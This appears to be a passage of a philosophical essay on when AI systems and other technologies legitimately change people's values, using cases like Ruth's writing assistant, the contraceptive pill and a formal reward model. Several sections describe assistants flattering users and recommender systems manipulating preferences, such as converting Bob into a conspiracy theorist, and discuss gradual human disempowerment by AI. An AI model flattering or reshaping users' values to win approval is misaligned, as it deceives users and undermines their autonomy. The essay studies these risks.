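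A second limitation is that the measure doesn't show whether a change of values was good for Ruth. If an AI turned her into someone who never wants to see her brother again, this part of her power would be intact as long as she could still visit him if she wanted to. Some people also want fewer options, as Alice did when she asked her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food. If the assistant obeys, it closes off one of her possible goals, and the calculation doesn't include her reason for wanting that. The proposal seems most useful as a safeguard that would let Ruth return to her earlier values if she came to regret the change. Other theories would have to judge which life is better for her.

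### The same benefit with less change

If a technology brings large benefits and also changes people, the benefits may justify the technology as a whole without justifying the change. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes use an app that reminds them to check their blood sugar, and it prevents nine strokes. Another version adds a companion that users become deeply attached to, and it prevents ten. The companion prevents only one additional stroke. That may be enough to justify the attachment of 1,000 people, but the company shouldn't count the other nine in the companion's favour.

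The comparison is harder when the benefit depends on the change in users. Users might delete the plain app within a week and keep checking their blood sugar only because they don't want to disappoint the companion, in which case the plain app doesn't offer the same benefit. The alternative also has to be available in practice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that technology can meet people's needs better than aid or institutional reform, which may run into political obstacles or take decades. They point to what mobile phones have done in poor countries. Someone who objects that phones change their users would need to identify another way to give the same people similar help.

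Bostrom makes a similar comparison, though he is concerned with the risk of death. He considers what would happen if medicine, perhaps with the help of less advanced AI, greatly slowed ageing before superintelligence arrived. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with only as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would involve now. The first five years would count in full and the other 45 at about a tenth, for a total of 9.5 years.

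His formula for whether to launch at all gives a more striking result. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after the launch, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

risk < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If ordinary medicine had already brought the death rate down to m₁, the death rates would cancel and the limit would be 1 − q₀/q₁. The limit would be zero if life after the launch were no better than before, and 50% if it were twice as good. So if people could get the extra years without the launch, the case for launching would depend entirely on how they rate the new life, and they might rate it very differently before and after it had changed them.

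No such medicine exists yet, and the possibility of one is a poor reason to withhold help from people who are dying now. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people would die during a five-year delay. Not all of those deaths would be preventable, but for anyone who could have been saved, a gentler technology that arrived five years later would come too late. The justification for changing people who already have what they need is much weaker. Ruth has enough to eat, a home and a doctor, and the assistant mostly gives her time.

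## Judging by how the change comes about

The standards discussed so far mostly compare Ruth's life or values at the start of the year with those at the end. They pay less attention to how she got from one to the other. Suppose two people who were bored by jazz come to love it. Daniel suspected he was missing something, so he went to concerts and listened closely for weeks until the music made sense to him. Elsa joined a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members revere it too. Daniel and Elsa may now enjoy jazz equally, but most people would object to how Elsa came to love it.

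On a process view, gains in welfare can justify a change of values only if the change came about in the right way. A value change is legitimate when it comes about in a way that respects the person's ability to determine her own values. The word "legitimate" comes from politics, where a government can come to power legitimately and still govern badly. We can therefore ask whether a change in Ruth was legitimate without first deciding whether her January or her December values are better.

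### Ammann's argument

Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) applies this idea to AI. The premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect how people's values change. Ammann concludes that the people who build AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

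Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, describes several ways values change. A new value can replace an old one, as when someone stops eating meat because she has changed her mind about animals. It can also join the old ones, as when someone who admires courage comes to admire compassion too. Or a person can refine a value, perhaps by deciding that honesty rules out misleading people as well as telling them falsehoods. Ammann thinks such changes are real mainly because human minds are limited and people keep meeting situations they have never considered. Ruth, for example, once had no view about whether a machine should help with a eulogy, so she had to form one.

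Ammann argues that Ruth's view was latent in her all along, as a sceptic might claim, only if it could not have turned out differently. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a strong state can keep the peace. If experience determines which view the child comes to hold, the child's values have changed. This matters for the process view because nobody can steer a change that has only one possible outcome.

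She suggests that Daniel and Elsa differ in how far each determined the change and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz after any concert. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult then weakened her ability to leave or reconsider. Many cases fall between these two. For example, a video site might show someone clip after clip about the joys of jazz until he becomes obsessed. Nobody forced him to watch, but he never set out to learn about jazz, and the site selected the clips partly to keep him watching.

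The philosopher Agnes Callard, whose work Ammann uses, describes how people can deliberately acquire a value they do not yet hold. They aspire to appreciate something, such as fine cooking, that they grasp only vaguely and in part. Daniel, for example, wanted to love jazz before he could. The student who enrolled for the salary and came to love poetry had no such aspiration at the start, but he could still have directed the change later by choosing to read more once the first poems interested him.

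AI systems can affect this process by influencing which arguments people encounter and how long they think about them. They can also hold people back. If Ruth's assistant had learned her taste in January and written every letter in that voice from then on, it might have kept her from developing a better one.

### Preferences about preferences

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from outright manipulation. They think telling these apart requires looking at what people want for their own preferences. A meta-preference is a preference about what one's preferences are or will be, such as that of someone who may enjoy a trashy film but wish she didn't. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences come about. Most people are happy to change through learning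 or deliberate effort, but few want an advertiser to change them through subliminal images or addiction.

Protecting people from all influence would be a mistake, because they sometimes want their tastes to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin 2022) gives the example of one of its authors, who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. Other researchers have proposed recommender systems that serve the preferences a user would have had without the system, which removes any incentive to alter the user. Ashton and Franklin object that this ignores the changes users would welcome. Their objection also applies to judging Ruth's year by the values she would have had without the technology, since she might have hoped the assistant would change her.

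Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so someone who detests opera but vaguely wishes she liked it does not have to go. They also point out that tests based on what people would want after calm, informed reflection already rely on a meta-preference for calm reflection. Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test may not suit people who think their truest preferences emerge in emotional moments.

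Law has tended to look at behaviour instead. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) criticised a draft of the European Union's AI law for defining manipulation by its effect on what people do. A system could distort someone's preferences now and affect her behaviour only much later. For example, Ruth might think less and less of an old friend for months before she first cancelled a visit.

### Reasons, flattery and convenience

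Suppose that by December Ruth no longer cares whether she writes her own first drafts. The assistant could have caused this change in very different ways.

The assistant might have given Ruth reasons. In April she asks whether drafting alone is worth the trouble. The assistant points out that it takes her six evenings a month and that she has complained of never seeing her friends, but also that drafting is often how she finds out what she thinks. She argues with it, tries a few weeks with its help and a few without, and decides she would rather have the evenings. This is close to Daniel's case. But an assistant that tells the truth can still choose which truths to mention. If it had left out the last point, Ruth would have reasoned well from one-sided information. A researcher could check for this by seeing whether the assistant also gives people reasons to use it less.

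It might instead have flattered her, calling every letter she approved warm and perceptive and her old habit perfectionism. This is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users at the cost of accuracy. Ruth would have come to feel that only an anxious person would rewrite such good letters. A writing teacher's praise depends on her students' work, so they can learn something from it. Ruth would get the same praise for any letter, so she would learn nothing about this one, but the praise would change her feelings anyway. A warning label might not help much. Some philosophers think manipulation has to be hidden, but Ashton and Franklin side with those who think it can work on people who know about it and understand how it works. For example, a customer who doesn't believe a salesman's compliments can still enjoy them and buy the coat.

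Or the assistant might have removed the occasions on which Ruth used to think. A finished draft appears above every message, and she can send it with one tap. She never decides to stop writing alone, but she no longer starts, and after some months the wish to write fades. Franklin and colleagues offer a model of how this can happen, in which people tend to prefer what is easy for them and often act in a new way before they come to prefer it.

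Nobody has lied to Ruth in this last version, and she could have switched the drafts off at any time. The change would be legitimate if legitimacy required only that nobody interfere with her, but she determined very little of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI systems, uses a more demanding standard. Under that standard, an AI distorts a user's value judgements if, for example, it gives a confident moral verdict and the user adopts it "without critical engagement". That seems right for advice about Ruth's brother. It would be absurd for every small preference, because people have to leave most of them unexamined, and Ruth may be glad never to think about email greetings again. Her preferences about how she changes can help to decide where the demanding standard applies. If she said in January that she wanted to work out her own feelings about her brother,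 the assistant should wait for her to ask before it drafts a letter to him.

### Being the author of one's life

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave a further reason to care about how people come to be as they are. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, an essay in *The Future of Human Nature*, he discussed parents who choose their child's genetic traits to suit their own tastes. All parents shape their children, but upbringing works largely through speech and reasons, so a child can eventually answer back. A girl whose parents always told her she would be a doctor can ask why, reject their reasons and break away. If they had built their wishes into her genes, she would face what Habermas called "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact".

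He feared that a designed child might not see herself as the sole author of her life. He also feared that she might not see herself as her designers' equal, because she could never change places with them. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, since parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree to it.

Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel, asked why a person should be more troubled by a gene her parents chose than by one she got by chance. Others objected that genes alone do not determine who a person becomes. In *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, Wienmeister (2022) answers the second objection by saying that Habermas's argument is about how people understand themselves and doesn't depend on how much genes determine. This is a fair defence, but the argument then relies heavily on how designed people would react to learning that they were designed,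 and Habermas himself admitted that they might get used to it and not mind.

Some upbringing is also hard to undo, as when parents drill a gifted child at tennis before she is old enough to accept or refuse. Habermas replied that if such training is irreversible, it is open to the same criticism as genetic design. His concern therefore extends beyond genetics to any case in which one person's intentions shape another who cannot answer them or revise the result.

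Much of this does not apply to Ruth. She had a character before she had an assistant, she chose to use it, and she can argue with it or cancel it. She can't argue, though, with the company's decision to train it to be agreeable, or to put a finished draft above every message. She encounters those decisions as features of the product, usually without being given reasons, and in that respect they resemble a genetic change. Habermas's worry also applies more strongly to someone who has used an assistant since she was six, because she would have no earlier adult self to compare with her present one.

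Everyone's values come partly from parents, friends and books, so nobody is the sole author of her life. A dispute in Denmark suggests a more modest standard of authorship. The country's culture minister concluded that the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg, who had used AI while writing his autobiography, had not written it himself. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, responds that an author is the person who can answer for a text, and need not be its only source. His claim is about writing, but it could also apply to values. Ruth would then be the author of her December values if she understood them and could defend or revise them, wherever they came from.

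### When the process produces the approval

Habermas accepted that a designed child would feel no alienation if she made her parents' hopes her own. But if her parents had also been able to give her a compliant temperament, her acceptance of those hopes would be part of the design.

Flattery could affect Ruth in the same way. In January she would have hated the thought of a machine's compliments changing what she cares about. By June she thinks of them as encouragement, and by December she approves of both the result and how it came about. If her approval makes the process legitimate, we need to know whether that approval came about legitimately, and asking for her approval again would raise the same question. Ashton and Franklin describe a practical version of this regress. A recommender that had to respect people's meta-preferences could change those first, and then change their other preferences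 with permission. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are relatively stable, since a new burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, but they do not know how hard it would be for a system to shift such preferences.

The regress might stop if people gave their approval before the influence began. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that can predict its effects on a user could ask her permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. Ruth's attitudes in January would then limit how the assistant may change her, but not what she may come to value. For instance, she could agree to hear arguments without knowing where they would lead. However, companies often cannot predict such effects, and Ruth could be wrong about what counts as good influence. A man who regards all therapy as brainwashing, for example,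 may later have good reason to change his mind.

It may be better to rely less on users' approval and more on whether they can contest what the assistant does. An outsider can check whether it gives reasons that Ruth can verify elsewhere, and whether it changes course when she objects. Neither answer depends on what Ruth has come to think of the assistant, so the regress stops there. But someone has to decide that openness to objection matters, and a person who values obedience or tradition might disagree. The process view therefore relies on a judgement about what is good for people, much as an objective list does.

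Users also need a real chance to reverse the change, and a cancel button alone doesn't give them one. Ruth might take one afternoon to adopt the assistant, but if she stopped using it, her reports might be late for four months before she could manage without it. Habermas wrote that "No dependence on another person must be irreversible." A company could respect something like this rule by helping users keep their skills in practice and take their records when they leave.

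Not every change can be required to be reversible, because nobody can unlearn how to read at will, and parents can't return to the life they had before. Some commitments are useful because they are hard to undo, as Alice's ban on unhealthy food was meant to be. If a change will be permanent, people need more information and more time beforehand. Being able to reverse a change also doesn't help users who have become too contented to consider it.

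But if we took the regress entirely seriously, nobody's approval of anything would count. Ruth's parents and teachers taught her to criticise things, and she did not approve their methods in advance. A more useful test is whether the process left her able to reject it. If the assistant's arguments persuaded her in April, but she dismissed some equally confident ones in May, her approval counts for something. It counts for much less if enough praise would have won her over to anything.

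### Good processes with bad results

Suppose the assistant gives Ruth balanced reasons, warns her about its likely effects and makes it easy to leave. She decides to care less about her letters, and a year later she is lonelier, because writing them had kept her close to people. She may have no complaint against the company, and she is entitled to carry on, but she is still worse off. If choosing her own values is good for her in itself, that makes up for some of the loss, though it might not make up for all of it.

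A company that offers the same assistant to millions of people cannot rely on process alone either. If it expects 70 of every 100 users to end up lonelier and gain little in return, honest warnings do not make the product beneficial. The warnings may be a reason for a government to allow it, just as adults are allowed to buy cigarettes labelled with a warning that smoking kills.

A flawed process can also have good results. The employer who sent a man to a literacy class did not ask him first, and on the strictest process view the benefit can't justify that. But the man could question his teacher, and learning to read made him better able to question everything else, including his employer. Flattery, by contrast, would leave Ruth less able to judge what was happening to her. The process view is more plausible if mild faults in the process can be outweighed but damage to a person's ability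 to judge it cannot. It would still forbid some changes that seem attractive, such as pressing a button that painlessly made everyone unwilling to fight. That might save a great many lives, but nobody would have had the chance to object.

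## Technologies that change a whole society's values

Most tests of whether a technology has benefited someone rely on comparing people it has changed with people it has not. Mill's competent judges must know both ways of living, and a company can interview users who gave up its assistant. If everyone in Ruth's country used an assistant from childhood, people who had lived without one would be hard to find.

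Ruth's values without the technology would also be harder to define. Suppose she refuses an assistant while everybody else has one. Her funders come to expect quick replies, so after a year she may care more about speed even without using one. Comparing that year with one in which she uses an assistant would show only the effect of her own use. To find the technology's full effect on her, we would need to compare her values in a society that has it with her values in one that doesn't. A trial that gives assistants to half its participants can't make that comparison, because both halves live in a society that has the technology.

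Consent also covers less when a technology changes a whole society. Ruth can agree to use an assistant, but nobody asks her whether other people should use one. If she later cancels, she may return to her old habits, but her funders will still expect quick replies.

### How the pill changed sexual norms

American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, when many people in Western countries strongly disapproved of sex before marriage, especially for women. Chastity has since lost much of its moral significance there, as Hopster (2022) observes in *Future value change*.

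Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, count the contraceptive pill among four cases in which technology played a notable part in radical moral change. In a summary of their study, the blogger Stephen Downes explains that technologies can change the consequences of people's choices, as the pill did by making intercourse less risky. An unmarried woman who became pregnant could lose her job, her chance of marrying and her family's support, so parents had a practical reason to teach their daughters chastity. The pill weakened that reason, and as people saw friends break the rule without suffering for it, disapproval became harder to keep up.

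Public norms may have changed more than private values. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, distinguishes what people think is good from what they think other people think is good. He draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of "pluralistic ignorance", in which people follow a norm they all privately reject because each expects the others to punish anyone who breaks it. Surveys in several countries, for example, have found low support for female genital cutting where the practice is widespread. If many people in 1959 privately thought the rules about chastity were too strict, they could have welcomed the new norms without changing their values. To judge the pill by people's earlier values, we would need to know what they privately believed as well as what they said in public.

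The pill also raised questions that the old rules didn't answer. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel use the pill as one of three cases to argue that new technologies disrupt morality partly by making people unsure what is right. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) adds that moral concepts shape a technology's effects. Its examples include reproductive autonomy, whose moral implications became clearer as new medical technologies arrived.

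The pill's share in the change is uncertain. Van de Poel calls its effect on sexual morality "alleged", and Hopster, Arora and colleagues say that technology is never the only cause of moral change. Women's work and education were also changing in those years. The old norms also limited access to contraception. One state law kept contraceptives from unmarried people until the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1972.

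Most people who took the pill saw avoiding an unwanted pregnancy as a benefit, both before and after taking it. The decline of chastity is harder to assess. A woman who thought chastity essential to a good life in 1959 would see its decline as a serious loss, while her granddaughter might not regret it. The decline could also affect women who never took the pill. A woman who wanted to wait until marriage to have sex could once have given the risk of pregnancy as her reason, and most men would have understood. By 1975 she might have had to defend a preference that fewer people shared.

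### Collingridge's dilemma

Societies may be unable to decide in advance whether to accept such changes, because a technology's effects on values are often indirect and hard to foresee. In nineteenth-century Britain, duelling lost its connection with gentlemanly honour partly because businessmen and tradesmen had taken it up. Hopster, Arora and colleagues propose that pistols helped duelling spread to the middle class. If so, pistols indirectly helped to break that connection, which gunsmiths are unlikely to have predicted.

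David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980: people cannot see a technology's implications while its development is still flexible, and by the time they can, the technology is so entrenched that it is very difficult to change (Kudina, 2023, *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*).

*Ethics from Within* (Kudina and Verbeek, 2019) applies Collingridge's dilemma to technologies that also change the values people use to evaluate them. Early on, nobody knows how those values will change, and by the time the effects are clearer, the values have already changed. A regulator who arrives late in the original dilemma knows what she would like to change but can't easily change it, whereas in the moral version she may no longer want to. For example, if using assistants has led her to value speed above everything else, she may see no problem with a country where nobody writes alone.

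Ethicists have tried two main ways around the dilemma. Some write scenarios of how a technology and people's morals might develop together, but Kudina and Verbeek think these are too speculative to be reliable. Others treat the introduction of a technology as an experiment that society should monitor and regulate, but Kudina and Verbeek criticise this approach for giving up on anticipating the technology's effects. They prefer to study how people reinterpret their values when they first meet a new product.

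Kudina and Verbeek use the example of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera and display, introduced in 2013. Google presented privacy as the wearer's control over her own data. In online discussions, other people worried about being filmed in restaurants and locker rooms without knowing it. Researchers could therefore see people rethinking privacy while the product was still new. Kudina and Verbeek claim only modest foresight for this method. Google Glass never caught on with the public, so it can't show whether early comments predict what people value once almost everyone owns a device.

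### Reinterpreted, revised and new values

Changes in a society's values can go to different depths. One account, based on the work of the American philosopher John Dewey, treats values as tools that people carry over from past experience and use to judge new situations. A technology can create a situation in which something feels wrong but the existing values give no clear answer. People then try to work out what to do, and their values may change in one of three ways:

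- **Value dynamism.** People reinterpret a value for one situation, as when they decided that privacy should protect them from a stranger's glasses. Their general idea of privacy may stay the same.
- **Value adaptation.** A new interpretation spreads to other situations and changes the general value. The internet preserved everything, and people lost jobs over old photographs. After years of such disputes, European law recognised a "right to be forgotten" in 2014.
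- **Value emergence.** A new value develops because the existing ones can't deal with a recurring problem. German foresters had a term for sustainability by 1713, but it became a widely shared value only in the late twentieth century, as people learned more about environmental damage.

The boundaries are disputable. Since 1974, British law has allowed people not to disclose some old convictions in many situations, so the right to be forgotten may be an old value applied to a new problem.

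These differences affect how far we can judge a change by earlier values. Someone from 1990 could easily understand a complaint about a hidden camera, but someone from 1800 might have had no opinion about sustainability. A defender of earlier values could reply that the person from 1800 cared about her grandchildren, and that sustainability follows from this once she knows the facts. That is plausible for sustainability, but it may not hold for every new value.

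The Deweyan account also gives a reason not to lock in present values, since people may need new ones to solve new problems. However, a society can lose its sense that something is wrong without solving the problem. If everyone stopped minding hidden cameras, they would no longer feel discomfort, but they might also lose something worth protecting. Dewey's followers can answer that a real solution must change people's circumstances as well as their feelings. To apply this test, we would have to decide which circumstances matter, and people may disagree about that once their values have changed.

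### Anticipating changes in values

The philosopher John Danaher proposes studying future values systematically, a project he calls axiological futurism. Researchers would map possible moral systems by asking what each counts as good, whose interests it includes, which values take priority, and how it distributes good things. For example, a two-by-two grid could show whether people care a lot or a little about equal opportunities and about equal outcomes. Danaher knows that the full map would be enormous, and that many moral systems on it would be too strange to be worth considering.

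Hopster thinks Danaher's map relies too much on the goods that philosophers already recognise. A list of such goods made before the 1970s might well have left out sustainability. He recommends keeping to "realistic possibilities", meaning futures that fit what people know about the world and have some positive evidence behind them, such as a historical precedent or a mechanism that researchers understand. He also suggests looking at how practices gain or lose moral importance. Carbon emissions have recently become a moral issue in Western countries, while birth outside marriage has largely stopped being one in England.

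Hopster doesn't expect researchers to predict which of these changes will happen. Climate scientists may think it unlikely that the Atlantic's main current system will collapse this century, but policymakers still need to consider it because the damage would be so great. He suggests that designers likewise start with the changes in values that would do the most harm, check whether they are realistic, and make products that people can adapt. The designers of an assistant, for example, might worry that people will stop valuing the ability to reach a moral judgement alone. They could include a mode in which the assistant only asks questions, even if few users want that now.

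This seems more practical than mapping every possible future. Designers would still use their present values to decide which changes are harmful, much as a panel does when it draws up an objective list. But if the product is adaptable, later users can undo at least some of the designers' mistakes.

### Judging large-scale interventions

In *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences*, Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) argue that the transition to zero emissions could bring larger net benefits if policies lead people to prefer walking, cycling and plant-based food. As with the city built around the car, the size of the benefit depends on which preferences the analyst uses to measure it.

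*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026) addresses this problem for large-scale interventions. One possible solution, which can work for small changes, is to use whichever preference fits best with the person's other attitudes. If a woman starts smoking, her craving conflicts with her wishes to stay healthy, save money and run with her children, so there is a good case for giving it less weight.

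The solution works less well when a person's other attitudes change too. Suppose a city plans to close its streets to cars, and a resident would pay 30 a month to stop the closure. Ten years after the streets close, she would pay 20 a month to keep them closed. By then she has taken a job nearby, made friends on her street and stopped thinking of a car as freedom. Each preference fits the attitudes she held at the time, so coherence is no reason to prefer either.

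An analyst could also treat her preference as imprecise and say that the closure is worth somewhere between −30 and +20 a month to her. This range doesn't show whether she is better off, but it counts against a claim that the closure is worth 500 to her. The analyst can look at other evidence, such as whether she has fewer accidents, breathes more easily or sees more of her friends. If these have all improved, the closure probably benefited her. If her figures had been −300 before and −200 after, her preferences would have been strong evidence against the closure.

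This approach treats preferences as only one kind of evidence of welfare, which a strict preference theorist would reject. It also gives more influence to whoever selects the other evidence, especially when a technology changes people so much that the range becomes very wide.

### Children and later generations

Unlike the resident, who has preferences from before the closure, a child who grows up with AI assistants has no adult values from before she used them. As an adult, she might have approved of whatever world she grew up in.

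A society's values may change largely because older people die and younger people replace them. Van de Poel discusses the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that people form their values mainly before adulthood and change them little afterwards. If Inglehart is right, a technology could transform a society even though hardly any adult's values changed, and surveys that followed the same adults for ten years would miss most of the effect. Van de Poel also cites studies suggesting that adults' values can change after migration, education or a financial crisis, so Inglehart's view is probably too simple.

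If a few companies supplied assistants to most of a country's children, those children's values could become more alike. Parents also shape children's values, but they usually know the child, and children in different families turn out differently. If the companies made a mistake, fewer people would have grown up differently enough to notice it.

A technology can also affect who is born, which makes its effect on future people harder to judge. The pill changed when people had children and with whom, so many people alive today would never have been born without it. They cannot easily say that it made them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. Some philosophers conclude that we should judge such choices by how well people's lives go, whoever those people turn out to be. Anyone who counts only the welfare of people alive now cannot accept that conclusion. They could approve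 a technology because it helps today's adults, even if most of the change in values fell on people not yet born.

### Collective traps

Adults who can choose for themselves may have little real choice about using a product if it makes life worse for people who don't use it. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested for this effect in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. They then asked how students would value a deactivation that also covered other students at their university. Real money was at stake, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

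On average, users wanted $59 to give up TikTok alone and $47 to give up Instagram alone. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone on campus, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. The $59 compares using TikTok with being left out while others use it, although a standard analysis would treat it as TikTok's benefit to a user. The average user was $28 worse off than if nobody on campus had used TikTok. Together, these averages suggest that being the only person without TikTok was about $87 worse than having no TikTok on campus.

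The results cover students over four weeks, so they may not apply to older people or to permanent changes. A month without TikTok might also appeal to people as a break. But the study shows how adding up what individual users would pay can give the wrong sign for the group.

People can be caught in this kind of trap without their values changing. The students judged both situations by the values they held at the time, and many would have preferred to leave together. If the trap lasts for years, though, people may stop wanting to leave. For example, if every charity uses an assistant to send more applications, funders may receive more applications but award the same amount of money. Ruth and her competitors might all prefer to stop, but each would lose grants by stopping alone. After ten years, new staff may see a hundred applications a month as normal. It would therefore be better to ask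 people early on whether they want a collective exit, while many still remember the alternative.

### When institutions no longer need people

Governments and markets sometimes get people out of such traps because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs human writers and audiences. People can influence these institutions deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed, since a government that relies on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken this dependence without any sudden takeover.

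If AI systems take over more of this work, each institution has less reason to respond to people. These effects can reinforce one another. A company that employs few people may spend its profits lobbying for rules that suit it, and a state that taxes AI companies instead of workers may welcome those rules. AI-generated media could then make the new arrangements seem natural. Each step might look reasonable to the people taking it, because a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't.

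A technology that changes a whole society's values could make people richer and more comfortable at first. A government that judged it by present welfare, checking only incomes and satisfaction each year, might approve every step of its adoption. By the time people's welfare began to fall, they might no longer have the economic or political power to do anything about it. Their values might also have changed so much that they no longer wanted that power.

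The main objection is that people would still own companies and elect governments, and that AI systems that served them faithfully would warn them about losing control. If each person had a capable assistant that understood the danger, people might coordinate better than they do now. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore seems to hold only if AI systems don't serve people well or people ignore good advice.

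But good individual advice may not be enough. An assistant could truthfully tell a company director that her firm will fail unless she replaces its staff, and other assistants could give her competitors the same advice. The assistants would all be serving their users while helping to produce a result that most of those users did not want. Better assistants could also help the companies negotiate and enforce an agreement to avoid that result, and nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger. Companies would have less reason to agree if the people who gained most from replacing workers could ignore everyone else.

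States that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison. Many depend little on their citizens' taxes and give those citizens little political power. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s. Its example suggests that institutions can stay accountable to people they have come to need less, at least if those institutions were already strong. The comparison is limited because Norway's government and businesses still needed human workers, officials and soldiers.

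## Which values an AI system is built to serve

The engineers who train Ruth's assistant have to settle whether her January values or her December values should decide, though philosophers can leave the question open. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, engineers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second program to predict these judgements, then adjust the assistant until its answers score well with that program. The assistant therefore learns to give answers that somebody approves of at a particular moment. If approval can change, choosing the moment also means choosing whose values count, even if nobody at the company thought of it that way.

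AI products already differ in which of their users' values they serve. A recommender system that learns from clicks collects each click as it happens, so it serves what users want from moment to moment. An assistant trained on users' ratings serves what they want after reading its answers, which may already have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain sycophancy. A system can also infer preferences that people don't have. It may infer from clicks alone that people want clickbait, or from a beginner's chess moves that he is trying to lose.

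### A model in which values can change

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The system takes actions that move the world from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores each move. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change, and let the system's actions change it. Their model has five parts:

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in.
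- Θ (theta) is the set of states of mind the person can be in. Each one, written θ, includes anything that affects how she rates events, such as her values, beliefs and mood.
- A is the set of actions the system can take, which usually includes doing nothing.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the system takes action a when they are in s and θ.
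- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that someone in state of mind θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′.

Under the transition function T, an action can affect what the person values next as well as what happens in the world. The reward function R_θ lets people use their current values to score events they would live through after those values had changed. In January, Ruth can score a December in which she no longer writes her own letters, and she may score it differently when December comes.

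A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon H is the number of steps over which the system adds up scores. A policy is best by θ if no other policy has a higher expected total when R_θ scores every step. The situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by every θ the person could reach, and somebody then has to decide which values count. If one policy is best by every θ the person could reach, the system can follow it without anyone making that decision.

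A designer who treats Ruth's state of mind as part of the world and writes one reward function that takes it into account still has to decide how that function should score a day on which her January and December values conflict. The obvious choice is to use the values Ruth holds on that day, but other choices are possible.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, gives each step one of these scores:

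| | System shows conspiracy material | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original values | −100 | 10 |
| By his values as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

At the next step, he has a conspiracy theorist's values if the system shows him the material and his original values if it does nothing. The best policy is never to show it by his original values, but always to show it by his new ones, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

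Now suppose the system simply adds up Bob's scores as he gives them. The first time it shows him the material it loses 100, because he still has his original values. Every time after that it gains 100. Over H steps the totals are

always influencing: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

doing nothing: 10H.

Over two steps, influencing Bob scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, influencing him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, and the gap keeps growing. So over any horizon longer than two steps, the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Nobody has to intend this, because influencing him creates more approval than it loses.

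A critic could say that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist for a year, he should score the first video far lower than −100. He would have to rate it below −32,750 to keep influence from being worthwhile over 365 daily steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to make influence worthwhile again, and that this could continue without end, like two voters exaggerating their preferences to outvote each other.

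This reply assumes that Bob can choose his scores strategically. If the scores were honest measurements on a common scale, he couldn't choose them, and a hedonist might accept that Bob is better off converted. But Pettigrew's attempts to put two selves on one scale showed how hard that is even for a careful person judging her own life, and clicks and ratings are much cruder evidence than her judgment.

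The same numbers also fit a very different case. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. After exercising, she is full of energy and wants the trainer to nudge her, even when she will be too tired to want it. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but stop the recommender from converting Bob. To do both, a designer needs to know more than the scores, such as whether the change of values was legitimate.

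### Serving the values people start with

An obvious remedy is to learn what Bob values before the system influences him, and to keep serving those values. The system would then leave him as he is. A designer could do this by training a reward function on Bob's present judgements and never updating it.

This rule gives a bad result for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike being one. By his original values, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep encouraging him to stay. Derek then rates every step of his new life at −10. The rule sets no limit on how low these ratings can go, because it doesn't count them. It also fails to preserve his original values, because living as a poet satisfies them but also destroys them.

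The rule can also hold people back. If a therapy chatbot learns its reward function from a man who believes his unhealthy habits of thought are right, it may keep encouraging habits he might otherwise have come to question.

Lock-in is even more likely if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his values. The system will then keep showing him conspiracy material. If he stops believing the theories, the system's best action according to his initial values is to convert him again. Retraining the system every few months may not help, because by then Bob would just say again that he wants the material.

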